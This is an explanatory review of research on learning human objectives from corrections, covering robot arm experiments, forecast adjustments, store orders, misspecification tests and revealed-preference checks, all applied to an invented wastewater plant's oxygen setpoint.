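A system's past performance also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised 64 attempts at the shape task. For half of the participants, the researchers programmed the arm to succeed on 75% of attempts if left alone, and for the other half on 25%. Participants believed the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

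| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would have succeeded, but the person corrected them | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Attempts that were going to fail, but the person left them alone | 2.8% | 11.3% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They suspect that people expected more of it and stepped in at any sign of trouble, while giving the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt. They did not test this explanation directly. The rate of needless corrections also varied widely between people, so a few participants may have made many of them.

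These rates affect how much a learner can infer from a correction. People were about 10 times as likely to correct an attempt that was going to fail as one that was going to succeed with the competent robot, and about 44 times as likely with the incompetent one. A correction was therefore weaker evidence of a fault when the robot was competent. The lack of a correction was stronger evidence that the attempt would succeed, favouring success by about 32 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the incompetent robot.

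Wang and colleagues give the opposite advice, warning against reading uncorrected attempts as approval of a competent robot. They report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1% of the incompetent robot's. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of their results, because the rates in the table and the number of attempts of each kind give shares of about 1% and 26%.

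### Better than the robot, worse than a demonstration

People who correctly decide that a robot needs help may still help badly. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish the task after it by the number needed after the reference's best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, while actions in ordinary demonstrations, where a person did the whole task, averaged 1.91. If the reference's best action left 20 steps to go, a takeover action with the average score would leave about 63.

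In 83% of takeovers, the robot moved towards the goal more slowly than the reference would have, and in 30.1% it ended up further away. Even so, every participant's corrections were better than the robot's actions more than half the time, with rates ranging from 51.8% to 69.9%.

Some of these apparent errors may be differences of method. An object can be picked up from the left or the right, and a person who picks it up from the left will score badly if the reference has learned to use the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences account for much of the gap between people's corrections and what the robot eventually learned to do. Similarly, if an analyst scored operators against a simulation of the plant, a crew that controls ammonia by a different but workable method would look unskilled.

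### Evidence before and after the takeover

A learner can use a correction by assuming only that the person preferred the corrected behaviour to what the robot was about to do. It need not assume that the correction was the best possible action. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, applied this idea to 876 corrections from the shape task, using only those that came in the first 90% of the planned movement.

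Each correction supplied pairs of situations. The most successful pairs from after the takeover matched points along the corrected path with points along the path that the robot had planned, and treated the corrected point as the better of the two. The most successful pairs from before it compared neighbouring moments and treated each moment as worse than the one before, on the theory that people step in when things have been getting worse. A neural network then learned a value *V* for each situation from the formula

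P(*a* preferred to *b*) = Φ((*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in people's preferences. This closely resembles a Boltzmann choice between two options, with a bell-curve error in place of the Gumbel one. A small σ has the same effect as a high β.

Pairs from after the takeover were particularly good for working out which hole the person had in mind, while pairs from before it were best for forecasting when the person would step in. A model that used both kinds did about as well on each task as one that used only the better kind for that task. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when Wang and Fitzgerald tested it on people whose corrections it had never seen. The order of events also mattered, since forecasts got worse for five of the six models when the researchers shuffled the sequence of learned values.

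For the pairs from after the takeover, the error in locating the hole was 1.57 when the value function *V* had to be a weighted sum of features, but only 0.07 when *V* could be curved. (The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match.) The learner in the invented plant uses a weighted sum of energy use and ammonia margin, so it may not be able to represent what a crew wants even if it has the right features.

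This method used information that would not be available in a plant. Its training included the true position of the hole, and its forecasts covered only attempts that a person later corrected. Wang and Fitzgerald also have not yet tested whether a robot that acts on the learned values needs fewer corrections.

The timing of a correction is only sometimes useful. In tests of goal inference, Wang and colleagues tried to locate the hole from where the person first gripped the arm and which way they pushed it. Adding the time of the takeover improved the estimate for corrections in the first 90% of the movement, but made it worse when the researchers included the very last corrections. By then the arm was usually near the hole, so the grip position was already a good clue. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people generally released the arm very close to the hole.

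A setpoint that an operator types in is more like the release point than the first push. If a crew enters 1.9 mg/L and leaves it there, the time of the entry probably adds little evidence about the level they want, but it may help show what prompted them.

### Using corrections without copying them

Because corrections are often poor demonstrations, Teegavarapu and colleagues designed a robot that treats them as hints about what to try. Robots that learn by trial and error usually keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their method, Q-OIL, keeps two and trains them towards different targets:

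task estimate → task reward + γ × task estimate at the next step

optimistic estimate → task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate at the next step

The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only steps under human control earn the bonus. The robot tends to choose actions with a high optimistic estimate, so it explores what people did. A second, weaker training term pushes it toward copying them.

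With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of earlier moves. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The move that got the robot stuck would gain 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 just because a person then stepped in, so the robot would learn to get stuck. With two estimates, that move gains nothing, because both targets take future value from the task estimate, which never includes the bonus. As the robot improves and people take over less often, fewer of its training examples carry a bonus, so the effect fades.

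Across simulated and real robots, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than competing methods', with about 30% less human effort. In one test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a test tube of coffee beans and pour them into a beaker. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts with Q-OIL and three of ten with the strongest alternative. When a simulated supervisor gave perfect corrections, methods that copied them did about as well, so the advantage depends on corrections being imperfect.

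Q-OIL also requires the robot to receive a signal when it has completed the task. A plant controller learning the objective from corrections has no such signal. It could apply the rule to an agreed part of the objective, such as staying within the discharge limit, but it would not learn from this how much margin a crew wants beyond that.

### Adjusting a sales forecast

Many companies use software to forecast sales from past figures, and staff then adjust the forecasts. This resembles correcting a controller's setpoint, except that actual sales soon show whether the adjustment was right. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected more than 12,000 adjusted forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. They counted an upward adjustment as being in the right direction if sales exceeded the software's forecast, and a downward one if sales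 fell short of it. The manufacturers' results follow, with "small" and "large" meaning adjustments below and above the median size.

| Adjustment | Right direction if small | Right direction if large |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% |

Small upward adjustments to forecasts were little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that forecasters made some small changes as a kind of "calling card", to show that they were doing their job. A large change takes more nerve, so people tend to make one only when they have a good reason, such as a planned sales promotion.

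Upward adjustments also tended to go too far. At the manufacturers, the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6% of actual sales after upward adjustments, and fell from 46.9% to 26.6% after downward ones. The median error fell after both kinds of adjustment, so a minority of very bad upward adjustments caused most of the increase in the average. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism, and reach the same conclusion in the published article, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009).

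Being wrong did not reliably stop people from repeating the mistake. Overall, 34.4% of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, compared with 43.3% of those that followed a wrong one in the previous period. If the earlier mistakes had been only about timing, such as a promotion taking effect a month late, the next adjustment should have been right more often than usual.

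People can repeat a correction for years even if it isn't a good one. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin followed a pharmaceutical company for 15 years. Managers there believed that they relied heavily on their statistical software, but they overrode it for most forecasts, often making them less accurate.

The retailer's adjustments looked even worse. Upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a forecaster might enter 550 to avoid running out. That was a mistake as a sales forecast, but it may have been a sensible stock level. Nobody at the company had decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether the adjustments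 led to too much stock, so it's impossible to tell from the records how sensible it was.

An oxygen setpoint of 1.9 mg/L could be misread in the same way. If the crew is protecting the plant against an occasional ammonia surge, the extra oxygen will look wasteful on nearly every night, when no surge comes.

Explanations from the forecasters might have exposed the misunderstanding sooner. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

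### Store managers who knew about the shelves

Repeated overrides at a supermarket chain contained useful information. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) compared the orders software recommended with those managers placed for 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

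Regression showed that the managers' changes depended on factors such as the size of a delivery case relative to daily sales, the available shelf space and the uncertainty of demand. The researchers concluded from this that managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from well-stocked shelves, both of which the software left out.

The researchers then built a rule that imitated the managers' changes, and it outperformed the managers by spreading the handling work more evenly while keeping about the same amount of stock. The published article of the same name credits the idea to management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers' decisions are sound on average but vary too much from one occasion to the next. A rule fitted to many decisions follows their average without that variation.

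The rule's success doesn't prove that the managers had the right objective for the chain, because the researchers had inferred the benefit of an even workload from the managers' own behaviour. But the similar stock levels suggest that keeping the workload even did not require holding more goods.

A plant could run the same analysis on its own log. If corrections vary with the results of settling tests, which the controller never receives, the crews are probably responding to settling. If corrections vary only by crew, style or habit becomes a more likely explanation.

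### Where the Boltzmann model falls short

These records agree with the Boltzmann model in one respect. The model predicts that people will make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and large forecast adjustments were in the right direction more often than small ones. Other results conflict with how learners usually apply the model.

The takeovers in the robot experiments depended on what had happened beforehand, but many learners assume that a person's choice depends only on the current situation and the available options. This is fairly easy to fix by including the last few hours of readings in the learner's description of the situation.

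Learners also commonly use β as the only variable in how reliably people choose. Raising β makes both kinds of error rarer. With the competent robot, however, people made more needless corrections and missed fewer necessary ones, which a change in β alone cannot produce.

Xing's formula, which adds a default tendency η to the Boltzmann model, can account for it. Suppose that correcting a failing attempt is worth +1 and correcting a successful one is worth −1, so that

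log odds of correcting = η ± β.

Fitting this model to the average rates in the two-robot experiment gives β of about 2.9 for the competent robot and 3.0 for the incompetent one, while η falls from about +0.7 to −0.9. This suggests that people could tell good attempts from bad ones equally well in both groups, but were more willing to step in when the robot was competent. A learner without η would wrongly treat this change in willingness as a change in reliability or in what people wanted.

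In the basic model, people's choices scatter around the best option with no preferred direction, whereas the errors in the forecasting records lean one way. A learner could add a term for a general upward tendency. But the manufacturers' forecasters apparently leaned upwards out of optimism, while the retailer's did so to avoid running out of stock. The same term would fit both, so removing it as bias would also discard the retailer's aim.

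The Boltzmann calculation usually treats each correction as independent evidence and multiplies the odds each time. When one wrong upward adjustment makes another more likely, ten such adjustments provide less evidence than ten independent decisions, so the learner will become too confident.

### What may carry over to a slow plant

The supermarket study is probably the closest to plant operation. Store managers received regular advice from a computer, could overrule it, and knew about local conditions that it left out. Crews at a treatment works are in much the same position, although the effect of aeration on settling may take much longer to appear than the effect of a late delivery, which shows up on the shelf within a day.

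Stalled progress may well prompt corrections in plants too, but dead time can make progress look stalled when it isn't. If a change takes two hours to have any effect, progress will seem to have stalled for those two hours even when the controller has already done the right thing. An analyst testing the progress model on plant data should therefore measure progress over a period longer than the plant's dead time, and check whether crews tend to step in before the controller's last change could have worked.

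The effect of competence is more speculative. The robot experiment lasted about an hour and its participants came from a university community, whereas operators may work with a controller for years. If the effect carries over, crews will correct smaller faults as a controller improves. The number of corrections might then stay level even as the controller gets closer to what they want.

Corrections are harder to judge by their outcomes in a plant than in forecasting. Changing a forecast has little effect on demand, so analysts can compare both the original and the adjusted figure with actual sales. Raising the oxygen setpoint changes the ammonia level that follows, and nobody sees what would have happened at the old setting. Analysts can often still check the expectation behind the correction. If crew A raises the setpoint because it expects a heavy load of sewage after a storm, analysts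 can use the flow and ammonia at the plant's inlet to check whether the load arrived, because aeration happens further downstream and cannot affect those readings.

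## How can a learner tell that no objective it knows explains a correction?

A learner can work out which of its objectives fits a correction best, but even the best may fit badly. Suppose a correction has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one objective and 1 in 100,000 under the only other one. If the two objectives start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 99%. Because the objectives' probabilities must add up to one, a poor explanation can look almost certain when the others are much worse.

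A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of objectives it can consider. *Misspecification* means that the person's real objective is not in that set. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for misspecification in robots that people correct by pushing on the arm. If the robot can represent what someone wants, their push should be a fairly efficient way to get it. If the push looks inefficient under every objective in the hypothesis space, the person probably wanted something the robot can't represent.

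*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole task. Both versions use the Boltzmann model's confidence parameter, β, much as Fisac and colleagues did for a walker who stepped around a coffee spill. A low β for every objective the learner knows suggests that none of them explains what the person did.

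### From a push to an estimate of β

Ideally, the robot would update the probability of every combination of objective and β after each push. That was too slow for a seven-joint arm that had to respond while the person was still pushing, so Bobu and colleagues split the calculation into steps.

The robot first measures the push *u*, the set of turning forces at its joints. It then bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates the features of the bent path, such as the cup's height above the table.

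Next, it searches for *u*∗, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. The effort of a push is ‖*u*‖², the sum of its squared forces. Among pushes with the same result, the Boltzmann model makes those with more effort less likely. As a function of β, the probability of the observed push is proportional to

β^(*k*/2) × exp(−βλ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*∗‖²)),

where *k* is the number of independent directions in which someone can push and λ is the weight that people give to effort. The first factor grows with β and the second shrinks. Their product is largest at

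β̂ = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*∗‖²)).

The estimate is therefore high when the person wasted little effort. In a simplified example, people can push the arm only downwards or sideways, the only feature is the cup's height, *k* = 2 and λ = 1.

| Push | Downward force | Sideways force | ‖*u*‖² | ‖*u*∗‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight down | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 0.06 |

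Both pushes lower the cup by the same amount, so a learner that used only the features would infer the same thing from each. But someone who only wanted the cup lower would have no reason to push sideways.

The third step turns β̂ into a probability. Let *E* = 1 if some objective in the hypothesis space explains the correction and *E* = 0 otherwise. The size of β̂ depends on λ, so the researchers calibrated it on corrections where they had told people what to fix and therefore knew *E*. They fitted one curve to the β̂ values of explained corrections and another to those of unexplained ones. They fitted separate curves for each feature because people often disturb several features by accident. If a new β̂ is four times as common among explained corrections as among unexplained ones, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that *E* = 1 is 80%.

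Finally, the robot updates its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × *p* × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).

Here α sets the speed of learning, and *p* is the probability that *E* = 1 given both β̂ and the change in the features. The update has a minus sign because the weights are costs, so a push that lowers the cup raises the cost of height. The change in the weights ranges from zero when *p* = 0 to the ordinary update when *p* = 1. If the ordinary update would change a weight by 0.10, *p* = 0.8 reduces the change to 0.08 and *p* = 0.05 reduces it to 0.005.

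To calculate *p*, the robot also needs a model of unexplained corrections. Bobu and colleagues treat the features of these corrections as random scatter around the planned path. Someone has to choose the width of this scatter carefully, because at either extreme *p* approaches 1 and the robot learns from every correction.

### Three responses to an unexplained correction

When β is low for every objective, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask the person what they meant, discard the correction and carry on, or learn from it in proportion to its confidence, as in the update above. If a misunderstanding would be serious, *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) recommends asking. Discarding the correction suits a robot that already knows its main task and accommodates people's preferences only where it can.

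In a plant, the operator's setting should stand however the designers choose to handle an unexplained correction, since their choice affects only what the controller learns. Suppose crew A raises the invented plant's setpoint from 1.5 to 2.1 mg/L and no known objective explains the change. If the controller learns nothing from the correction, it will recommend 1.5 mg/L again the next day and the crew will have to repeat the change.

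A learner that updates in proportion to its confidence can still learn the wrong thing from repeated corrections. With *p* = 0.05, twenty repetitions of the same unexplained correction would change the weights about as much as one fully explained correction. If the crew was worried about settling, all of that change would go to the wrong features.

Asking operators avoids both problems, but they may struggle to answer. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) points out that the decision strategies of experienced chemical plant operators are often poorly documented and hard to explain even to fellow operators.

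It may help for the learner to ask about the specific feature it is unsure of. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people demonstrate a cup-carrying task to a real robot arm. Everyone knew all four aims of the task, including keeping the cup away from a laptop and from people. The learned objective improved by about 0.02, on a scale normalized by the range of possible results, when the robot named the feature it was unsure about and the learner gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. It got worse by about the same amount when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, or first showed people how it would do the task.

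The improvement was small, and the robot already had the right feature on its list. A controller with no feature for settling could only tell the crew that energy and ammonia did not explain the change, and ask what else they had in mind.

### What the experiments found

For the demonstration version, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop. The hypothesis space had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers compared 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

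When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct objective. In the other two, the person passed too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 still picked out the correct objective, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for one particularly good demonstration.

The researchers then told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three features. β was low for every objective, and combining the demonstrations made the low values more certain. The test should do this, because more evidence should not make a learner confident in an objective that nobody had.

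In an offline study of corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm once per run as it followed a fixed path. They tried to change the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from them. The researchers could then make the same push explained or unexplained by adding features to the hypothesis space or removing them. Explained corrections had a significantly higher β̂ (*F*(1,521) = 9.91, *p* = 0.0017).

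The β̂ values of unexplained corrections were close to zero. Those of explained corrections varied widely with people's skill, so a low value could also come from a clumsy push. The unexplained corrections changed the known features noticeably, so a robot without the test would have learned something wrong from them.

A further study tested the effect on learning by having 12 people correct the arm, which began by carrying the cup too high or at the wrong angle. In two of the four tasks, the robot had the feature that people needed to correct, and in the other two it did not. Each person used both a robot that always made the full update and one that scaled the update by *p*. The researchers measured *regret*, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path.

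| | Explained corrections | Unexplained corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with the scaled update | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.9991) | Significantly lower (*p* = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled during learning | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.1584) | Significantly shorter (*p* = 0.0025) |

(The *p* in this table is the usual measure of statistical significance, not the probability that *E* = 1.) Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update, including less need to undo their own corrections.

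The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a small loss on explained corrections. The researchers also showed everyone the ideal path beforehand, which made regret easy to measure but removed the disagreement about aims that a plant with several crews would have. When a feature was missing, the scaled update only reduced how much the robot learned that was wrong, and did not teach it what people wanted.

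### When a missing feature resembles a known one

The test can fail when a missing feature is *correlated* with a known one (the two tend to change together). Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from a person's body, but moved the person. Some participants now chose paths that also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the participant wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took a shorter path, and β stayed low for one of those.

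The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the sludge settles badly on two nights, and a crew raises the oxygen setpoint from 1.5 to 1.9 mg/L each time. The sewage load is heavy on one night and light on the other. For simplicity, assume energy use depends only on the setpoint.

| Setpoint (mg/L) | Energy use (units) | Ammonia margin, heavy load (units) | Ammonia margin, light load (units) |
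|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| 1.7 | 11 | 1.6 | 3.02 |
| 1.9 | 12 | 2.0 | 3.03 |
| 2.1 | 13 | 2.2 | 3.03 |

The learner considers objectives that value one unit of margin at 1 to 5 units of energy. On the heavy night, 1.9 is the best setpoint under every objective that puts this value between 2.5 and 5. Those objectives explain the correction perfectly, so the learner concludes that the crew cares a lot about ammonia, when the crew was thinking about settling.

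On the light night, the same correction uses 2 more units of energy and gains 0.03 units of margin, worth at most 0.15. The correction is at least 1.85 units worse than leaving the setpoint alone under every objective the learner considers, so none of them explains it.

Corrections made when there is little ammonia to remove are therefore particularly informative. But if the sludge settles badly mainly when the load is heavy, the plant may have few nights with both poor settling and little ammonia, and the learner could go on mistaking one concern for the other.

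A larger hypothesis space can make the problem worse. If the learner also considered objectives in which a unit of margin was worth 100 units of energy, it could explain the light night too, although no single value would fit both nights. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because a flexible enough learner can nearly always find an objective that fits a single correction. They recommend collecting more inputs from more varied situations.

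Another remedy is to change the situation deliberately. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup beside a laptop that a robot was supposed to avoid. Moving the robot's arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the four models tested could learn from these movements that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop instead. Only one of the four models, which described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, learned approximately the right feature. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with other people.

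A training simulator can show operators the same ammonia readings and recommended setpoint with different sludge settling results, which can't be arranged on demand in a real plant. If operators raise the oxygen only when the settling result is bad, ammonia is not the reason they raise it.

### When a known feature is hard to demonstrate

The opposite failure occurs when the learner has the right feature but people's behaviour doesn't match its definition. Bobu and colleagues defined closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every point on the path. The best path by this definition drops to the table immediately and then moves along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural but was inefficient by the robot's measure. A single demonstration left several objectives plausible, but all 12 together identified the right one.

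An operator's gradual change could look inefficient for a similar reason. Suppose a crew wants more ammonia margin, but site rules allow it to raise the setpoint by only 0.1 mg/L an hour, so going from 1.5 to 1.9 takes four steps. If the learner assumes the crew could have entered 1.9 at once, the first three settings look too low for anyone who cares about ammonia. Giving the learner the rule fixes this, because it then compares each setting only with those the crew could have chosen.

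Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose. Part of the difficulty is that a single β covers every feature. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the value of feature *i* and θᵢ its weight, positive if the person wants more of it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about θᵢ. The person may not care about the feature, or may care but have paid it little attention.

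To find such features, the method measures how much each one varies between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the method compares each feature's variation with that of simulated demonstrators who cared about it and others who ignored it. In simulation, asking about the features the method picked out generally recovered the objective with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random ones.

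By this reasoning, a crew that keeps the ammonia margin steady while energy use swings widely is probably watching the margin. But the plant's automatic controller may be keeping it steady, so an analyst should first measure how much the margin varies when nobody intervenes. The method also assumes that the list of features is complete, so it can show that a crew neglects a known feature but not that settling is missing from the list.

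### What could replace physical effort in a plant?

Typing 2.1 into a control screen takes no more effort than typing 1.6, so a plant can't measure wasted effort as the robot did. Even if it could, the test would fail when the oxygen setpoint is the only control and each setting gives a different energy use. Only one setting can then produce any given set of features, so every correction is the most efficient way to get its own result, and the test would never identify one as unexplained.

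Cost can take the place of effort. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, adapted the test to a simulated arm that a person steers from a keyboard while the robot helps. For each known objective, the robot adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing from there, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The result is the extra cost of what the person has done, and

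β̂ = *t* × *k* / (2 × extra cost),

where *t* is the number of time steps and *k* the number of directions of movement. In another version, the researchers add a constant to the extra cost, which keeps β̂ finite when the person makes no mistakes. When β̂ is 1 or less for the most likely objective, the person has full control.

In one test, the arm followed an ideal path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The ordinary calculation soon gave one of the known goals a probability close to 1, so a robot relying on it would have taken over and headed for the wrong place. But β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so the confidence test would have left the person in control.

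With *t* = *k* = 1 and a constant of 0.1, the formula gives a best β̂ of 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 for the heavy night in the running example and 1/(2 × 1.95) ≈ 0.26 for the light one. A threshold of 1 would flag only the light night. The plant would still need to calibrate that threshold, perhaps on a training simulator.

This version also needs a model of the plant that can predict energy use and ammonia at setpoints nobody chose. If the model underestimates how much ammonia the extra air removes, a sensible correction will look wasteful. A slip, such as typing 19 instead of 1.9, will also look wasteful, and a response to a stray reading may too. An unexplained correction is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the operator has an objective the learner doesn't know.

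In the closest industrial work, *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied 70 plans by human planners for a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in rotation. They modeled the planners' objective as a weighted sum of up to seven costs, including the cost of holding stock, shortages and gaps in production. They then chose the weights that minimized the total extra cost of the planners' decisions compared with the best feasible plans.

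A model with all seven costs predicted stock levels better than one with five, which did better than one with only the cost of holding stock. Comparing models this way is a simple way to find out that a hypothesis space is missing a cost, provided someone has already thought of that cost.

Dixit and colleagues drew seven conclusions about the planners and checked them with one of the plant's expert planners, who confirmed five and rejected two. One rejected conclusion was that planners trade off avoiding production gaps against keeping stock at the right level. The planner said they hardly ever leave the plant idle on purpose. The old plans did contain a few short gaps, possibly for reasons outside the model, and the researchers suspect that fitting these gaps made the weight on continuous production too low. If so, the weights absorbed the effect of a missing feature, and the researchers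 found the mistake only by interviewing the planner.

Dixit and colleagues know of no earlier study that inferred planners' objectives from real production plans in this way. Their method analyses plans made in advance, not corrections to a running controller, and it doesn't label any plan as unexplained. It is unclear whether anyone has built a test that identifies unexplained corrections to live setpoints.

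A measure of fit from operations research might let a learner tell when no objective it knows explains a correction. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015) finds the smallest change to a decision that would make it optimal under some objective, and uses that change to calculate a score between 0 and 1, similar to the *R*² of ordinary regression. A low score means even the best-fitting objective explains the decision poorly.

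Their score applies to one decision at a time and to linear problems, in which costs and limits follow straight lines. The best decision in such a problem lies on the edge of what the limits allow, unless every permitted decision is equally good. If energy use and ammonia margin both rose in a straight line with the setpoint, a crew that chose 1.9 from a range of 0.5 to 3.0 mg/L would then get a poor score even if it cared only about energy and ammonia. A plant would have to model the diminishing benefit of extra air before a low score could suggest that the objective was missing something.

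## Does a series of corrections fit any stable objective?

A single correction nearly always fits some objective if the learner can invent any objective it likes, but two corrections can contradict each other. Suppose the invented plant pays €20 per unit of energy one night and €10 a week later, with the same sewage load and sludge on both nights. An oxygen setpoint of 1.7 mg/L uses 11 units, and a setpoint of 1.9 mg/L uses 12. An operator chooses 1.9 on the expensive night and 1.7 on the cheap one.

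On the expensive night the operator paid €20 for the extra air, so its benefits were worth at least €20. On the cheap night the operator turned down the same benefits at €10, so they were worth at most €10. No fixed objective that weighs these benefits against the electricity bill can explain both choices.

The conclusion holds whatever the benefits are, even if they involve settling and the learner has no feature for settling. The single-correction test, by contrast, compares a correction only with objectives the learner already knows. But the conclusion requires the two nights to be alike. If a storm was coming on the expensive night, the extra air was worth more then. If crew A made one choice and crew C the other, each crew may still be consistent. An analyst should therefore test each crew separately and compare nights with similar loads and settling results.

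### Revealed preference

Economists test shoppers in much the same way. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids these preferences from running in a circle. If a chain of them leads from basket 1 to basket 5, then basket 1 must not have been cheaper than basket 5 when the shopper bought basket 5.

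Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the central result, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some stable objective explains them all. This is also equivalent to finding numbers *U* and λ, with every λ above zero, such that for every pair of occasions *k* and *s*

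*Uₛ* ≤ *Uₖ* + λ*ₖ* × *pₖ* · (*xₛ* − *xₖ*).

Here *xₖ* is the basket bought on occasion *k*, *pₖ* is the list of prices, *Uₖ* is the basket's value to the shopper, and λ*ₖ* is the value of an extra euro. A computer can quickly check whether such values of *Uₖ* and λ*ₖ* exist.

The theorem assumes that people always want more of each good. In a plant this is reasonable only over a limited range, since too much air harms settling. If there is only one good, any set of choices passes the test. The two nights above produced a contradiction only because the operator also valued the money saved. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) covers this kind of objective.

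To apply GARP itself, suppose an operator has €90 a day to spend on raising oxygen above 1.5 mg/L and sets separate levels for day and night.

| | Cost of each extra 0.1 mg/L, day | Cost of each extra 0.1 mg/L, night | Setpoints chosen (day, night) | Cost of this choice | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €20 | €10 | 1.9, 1.6 | €90 | €60 |
| Tuesday | €10 | €20 | 1.6, 1.9 | €90 | €60 |

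On Monday the operator could have chosen Tuesday's setpoints and had €30 left over for more air, so Monday's choice reveals a preference for Monday's setpoints over Tuesday's, while Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite.

The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious such a contradiction is. The analyst shrinks every budget by the same factor until the contradiction disappears. Here the factor is 60/90, so the index is 0.67; a consistent operator would score 1. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) recounts that Afriat first proposed this kind of measure for production, where the shortfall from 1 represents wasted money. The shortfall could also reflect people's inability to distinguish nearly identical options. An operator who cannot tell the effects of 1.8 and 1.9 mg/L apart might score below 1 without deliberately wasting anything.

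Krishnamurthy also describes the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of the decisions that are consistent with one another. If removing one correction out of 20 restores consistency, the index is 0.95, and the analyst knows which entry to check for a slip.

### How often would random choices pass?

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars asked how often people who chose at random would fail the test. If they seldom fail, a pass is weak evidence of a stable objective. In the two-day example, an operator who divided the €90 at random would fail only by spending heavily on the more expensive period on both days. The chance of spending that heavily is 1/3 each day, so random choices pass 1 − 1/9, or 89%, of the time. With five days at each set of prices, they pass only about 25% of the time.

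That benchmark may be too easy to beat, because real choices are seldom spread evenly over everything affordable. An alternative is to draw the random choices from those people made. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this to budgeting decisions by people and by GPT, a language model. Across four kinds of decision, choices drawn from the human data failed GARP at least 95% of the time, while those drawn from GPT's data failed between 8% and 26% of the time. By this benchmark, a pass is much weaker evidence of consistency for GPT than for people, as it would be for a crew whose setpoints hardly vary.

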